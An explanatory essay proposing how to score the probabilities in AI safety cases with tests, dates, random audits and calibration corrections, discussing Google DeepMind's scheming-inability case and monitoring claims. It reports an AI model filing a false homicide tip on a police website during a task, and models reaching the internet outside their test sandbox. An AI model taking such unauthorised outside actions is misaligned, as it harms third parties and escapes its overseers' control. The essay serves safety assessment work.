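Diemert and colleagues summarise an earlier study that provides better evidence against the methods. In it, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of numerical methods and mostly failed, or got implausible results. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby expect Assurance 2.0 to avoid these problems because it assigns numbers only after reviewers have checked the logic. Checking the logic first removes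 one source of error, but the probabilities in a logically sound argument can still be badly calibrated.

All 19 practitioners used review by colleagues or independent experts, and 12 looked systematically for doubts that could defeat a claim. One said this search had uncovered about 25 problems that earlier safety cases for the same product had missed. Searching for doubts is useful even without probabilities, so a scoring scheme should supplement it.

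Feakins and colleagues have a different objection to AI safety cases. They complain mainly that developers use the cases to justify release once a system is finished. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash when tested. They argue that a safety case should likewise cover an AI system's whole life, from before training until retirement. They say little about numerical confidence, although they expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with systems as unpredictable as frontier AI.

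They also criticise the original version of the cyber case for supporting its claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument. Barrett and colleagues expand the case with some of the missing steps, including the seven-day claim. These steps make the reasoning easier to challenge, but each one adds another probability to multiply.

### No published scores so far

As of December 2026, no AI developer or institute appears to have published probabilities for the claims in a safety case and then scored them against outcomes. Barrett and colleagues leave updating their probabilities with monitoring data to future work.

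Published conclusions tend to be stated in words rather than probabilities. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of autonomous actions that contribute to later catastrophes. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, it called the models' misaligned behaviour "unlikely to arise in ordinary use". Anthropic could easily turn the second statement into a forecast, for example by giving a 95% probability that reviewers will find no such behaviour in a random sample of 100,000 ordinary sessions by a stated date.

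Outsiders have reviewed the arguments without scoring them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend). It names METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports as the closest related work. Two of the reviewers tried a formal method of weighing the evidence and found that it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but that its numerical outputs were "not directly useful".

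### A proposal: give every claim a test and a date

The scoring scheme below is a proposal. It combines methods that researchers have tried on other kinds of question, but nobody appears to have tested the combination on a real safety case.

The organiser should begin by rewriting each claim so that people who disagree about it now would agree later on whether it had come true. Current safety cases fall far short of this standard. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that Google DeepMind's argument did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100–1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" might extend to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

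The claim that monitoring detects all new types of attack within a day needs similar work. Someone must decide what counts as a new type, when the day starts and who judges the result. An expert also needs to know how many attacks the claim covers before giving it a probability. If monitoring has an independent 99.3% chance of catching each attack in time, it has a 93% chance of catching all of the next ten but only a 50% chance of catching all of the next hundred.

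A better version would be "The monitoring team will report the next staged attack within 24 hours of its start." Outside testers would stage harmless attacks at random times without telling the team when. This also avoids a bias in the record of real attacks, which makes monitoring look faster than it is because attacks that nobody ever notices have no recorded detection time. The testers know when a staged attack began even if the team misses it.

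The claim about withdrawal depends on whether engineers can cut off access within a day and whether executives would give the order while customers were paying for the system. A drill can answer the first question, but the second calls for a forecast of how executives would behave when shutdown is expensive, as Barrett and colleagues recognise. The organiser should ask for a separate probability for each, since even a perfect drill is little evidence that executives would give the order. The drill also needs a clear starting point, such as a written order from a named safety officer, because nobody can observe the moment when "the top-level safety claim" becomes false.

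A date also keeps people from relying on old claims by default. The external review recommends that a safety case state how long it is valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. This is particularly important for AI, because the case depends on the system lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working to increase.

### Sorting claims by when they resolve

The organiser can then sort the claims into four groups:

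| When the claim resolves | Example | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The system scored no higher than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" baseline on a set of tasks | An independent team checks the records and repeats the evaluation |
| Soon after release | Monitoring detects the next staged attack within a day | A surprise exercise within six months |
| Slowly | No new type of attack made with the system's help causes over $1 billion in losses in the week after detection | A review after five years |
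| Never | Even without safeguards, the system would not help people carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting | None that could confirm it |

The evaluation result in the first row follows from the evidence, so Barrett and colleagues would give it a probability of 1. A scorer should be more careful, because a software fault or a copying error could still make the claim false, and an expert who had said 100% would then get an infinite logarithmic score.

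Reviewers can also test some broader claims before release by checking them against past events. Google DeepMind's argument included the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The external reviewers looked for counterexamples and found the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The failure was an accident, but it passed the reviewers' threshold for severe harm without any unusual skill at hiding. Their other example, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, cost about $460 million, which was below their threshold. Defining the premise precisely would settle whether such cases count before anyone gave a probability.

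Routine testing can also resolve claims. According to the external review, if a Google DeepMind model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the company assumes that other models developed before the next regular test will stay below it too. Each time, experts could estimate the probability that this assumption holds, and the next test would help score their estimate.

The claim about billion-dollar losses combines a fact about the past with a forecast. Anyone can check now whether any earlier type of attack, when it was new, caused such losses within a week of detection. It may take years to learn whether attacks made with AI will follow the same pattern, and if nobody mounts one, the claim comes true without a real test. The organiser should therefore record how many attacks occurred as well as whether losses stayed below the limit.

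One successful experiment without safeguards could refute the last claim in the table, but failed experiments could never prove that it holds in every realistic setting. If the organiser scored such claims only when someone refuted them, every scored claim would be false, and even well-calibrated experts would look overconfident. She should either leave these claims unscored or replace them with forecasts about a fixed set of experiments.

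Claims about development would address part of Feakins and colleagues' criticism. For example, a developer might claim that filtering the training data will reduce a model's ability to give harmful answers about chemical weapons by a stated amount. That claim could resolve long before release, and engineers would learn of a failure while they could still change the design.

### Scoring, correcting and marking the rest

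Experts should write down their probabilities separately and before the tests. When a claim resolves, the organiser should calculate both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, since the Brier score barely distinguishes 99% from 99.9%. The organiser should publish the average score for each group of claims as well as the overall average. If 20 difficult claims have an average Brier score of 0.20 and 180 easy ones have an average of 0.01, the overall average is 0.029, which hides the much worse scores on the difficult claims.

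Once enough claims have resolved, an analyst can fit a log-odds correction to the experts' answers. Even a moderate correction has a large effect when many probabilities are multiplied together. Suppose the fitted slope is 0.7, with no general bias towards "true" or "false". A stated 99.3% then becomes 97.0%, and the product of seven such components falls from the safety case's target of 95% to 81%.

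Few experts will have enough resolved claims to support a correction for probabilities so close to 100%. A correction based on staged attacks may also be wrong for claims about executives or criminals, so the organiser should fit a separate one for each type of claim.

Claims that never resolve can be checked only indirectly. An expert who gives each of seven components 99.3% but puts the chance that all are true at 90% has contradicted herself, because her own figures imply at least 95.1%. Her confidence should also fall when reviewers confirm a serious doubt about the evidence. Reciprocal scoring could reward her for predicting the median estimate of a separate panel, preferably one that does not work for the developer. None of these checks can find an error that everyone shares, so the safety case should mark the resulting probabilities as unscored, and any total that includes one as partly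 unscored.

### Random audits of 200 claims

Testing every claim may cost too much, and developers will want to test the ones that worry them, which produces selective resolution. Organisers can correct this with audits if they choose the claims at random and know each claim's chance of selection.

Suppose a safety case has 200 testable claims, and reviewers find 20 of them worrying. The organiser audits ten of those 20 and 18 of the other 180. Four of the ten fail, and so does one of the 18.

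| | Worrying | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the case | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Claims audited | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Audited claims that failed | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Claims that each audited claim represents | 2 | 10 | |
| Estimated failures in the whole case | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Of the 28 audited claims, 5 failed, a raw failure rate of 18%. But the organiser audited half of the worrying claims and only a tenth of the rest, so each audited worrying claim should count as two claims and each of the others as ten. This weighting gives an estimate of 18 failures among 200 claims, or 9%.

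The same weights correct the experts' scores. Suppose the experts gave every worrying claim a 70% chance of being true and every other claim 95%, an average of 92.5% across the whole case. They look overconfident by about ten points compared with the unweighted success rate of 82%, but by only 1.5 points compared with the weighted rate of 91%. Weighting also lowers their Brier score from 0.123 to 0.072, which is slightly better than the 0.082 they would have got by giving every claim the estimated base rate of 91%.

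The weighted rate is a fairer estimate, but it is imprecise. It would have been 4% if none of the 18 ordinary claims had failed, and 14% if two had. Auditing more ordinary claims would improve its precision most, although an organiser who mainly wants to find faults might prefer to audit more of the worrying claims.

When a failure comes to light by accident, the developer should repair it at once, but the organiser should not simply add it to the audited sample, because successes do not come to light in the same way. Weighting cannot correct for the absence of claims that have no chance of selection. For example, audited drills cannot represent a claim about what a withheld system would have done, however many of them there are.

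### The false police tip as an outcome

An incident in 2026 shows what a failed monitoring claim could look like. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model submitted it. Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover the tip, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

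Suppose a safety case had claimed that monitoring would detect the model's next unauthorised submission to an outside website within a day, and detection took longer. An expert who gave the claim 99.3% would have a Brier score of 0.986 and a logarithmic score of 4.96. An expert who gave it 60%, the illustrative figure for detection in the cyber case, would have a Brier score of 0.36 and a logarithmic score of 0.92. The delay was 57 times as likely under the second expert's estimate as under the first's, which is substantial evidence for the second expert on this claim, but one outcome can't establish that either expert is calibrated.

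The tip does not resolve the leaf claim in the cyber case, because a false message to the police is not a new type of cyberattack. Counting it afterwards would mean changing the question to fit what happened, so the organiser needs to decide beforehand which incidents count.

Developers can also search for outcomes they missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) describes how Anthropic looked for models that had reached the open internet during tests. Such a search can resolve claims about past behaviour but may miss some incidents. Independent reviewers could estimate how many by checking a random sample of the transcripts not flagged in the search.

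All four cases occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Like the three meltdowns at Fukushima, these failures had a common cause, so they should count as roughly one surprise, not four.

### 427 successes in a row

The 99.3% that each component needs is very hard to verify. The organiser needs about 427 successes in a row to support it at the usual 95% confidence level, by the same calculation as for a clean accident record (0.993⁴²⁷ is just below 5%). At one staged attack a week, that would take more than eight years. If one test fails, she needs 676 in all.

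The tests must also be independent and representative. Repeating one familiar attack 427 times would mostly show that the team had learned to recognise it. The developer will probably replace the model and change the monitoring long before the eight years are over, after which the old results would be only indirect evidence about the new system.

Testing the whole response at once is much more efficient. If the target for the seven-day claim is 95%, 59 successful exercises in a row are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 5%. Each exercise covers detection, revision and withdrawal together, so the organiser doesn't have to assume that the three are independent. At one exercise a week, this would take just over a year.

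Even complete exercises don't test important parts of the claim. Somebody has to design each attack, so it can't be entirely unforeseen, and executives may behave differently when a real shutdown would cost them money. A target of 95% may also be far too low for a severe risk. Supporting 99.99% would take about 30,000 successes, which is probably too many to collect, the same problem reactor engineers faced.

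### Withheld and repaired systems

Forecasts about how the most dangerous systems will behave in public use may never be scored, because developers may not release those systems. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had expected to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). If an expert had given a 70% chance that the model would cause no serious incident in its first six months of public use, there would be no outcome to score her forecast against.

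Withholding a model that fails its safety tests is sensible, but it biases the record of scored forecasts. A model judged 99% likely to be safe is released, so that forecast can be scored, but a forecast of 70% leads to cancellation and is never tested. Results from released models therefore can't show whether experts are too pessimistic about the ones they reject. Random audits would require releasing some rejected models, and nobody should release a dangerous system to check a forecast.

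A developer can still test a withheld model in a closed environment, and experts can forecast the results beforehand. The results can be used to score claims about the model's behaviour in that environment, but they do not show how millions of users would treat the model or what it would do with access to real systems. The claim that the environment is closed also needs testing, as the misconfigured evaluations show.

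Repairs remove outcomes in a similar way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment or use unexpected internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. A forecast about the same model without the classifier no longer describes the system in use.

The organiser should attach every probability to a particular version of the system and its safeguards. If a repair comes before the test date, she should record the claim as unresolved, not as a success. Where it is safe, testers can also run the old version to see whether the original claim was true. Without these tests, the original forecasts would look better than they were, because developers would repair the weakest parts first and only the surviving claims would be scored.

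### Authors who want approval

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the score matters more to the expert than anything else that depends on her answer. Suppose an employee thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true, but her company needs 99.3% to approve a release. Reporting 99.3% increases her expected Brier penalty by only 0.0086 and her expected logarithmic penalty by 0.18, which are unlikely to matter more to her than the release.

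A safety case can be biased even when the developers who write it are honest. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a case that developers write about their own system. Developers also choose the claims, so they can raise their average score by adding easy ones or write a test that the system is sure to pass. An outside body should therefore approve the tests, select the audits and collect at least some of the probabilities from people who gain nothing from a release.

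Outsiders also have a stake in the result if their next contract depends on the developer, and they usually know less about the system. The six external reviewers of Google DeepMind's case each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with the company and no detailed description of the system or of how staff would use it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) add that frontier developers do not currently give customers safety cases for the models they supply.

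To use the knowledge of both groups, employees could first give their probabilities and explain them, and outsiders could then make their own forecasts with access to the same evidence. If the employees' probabilities were consistently higher, the audited claims would help to show whether they knew more or were too hopeful. Developers would have to show outsiders the evidence before release, when they have the strongest commercial reasons to keep it private.
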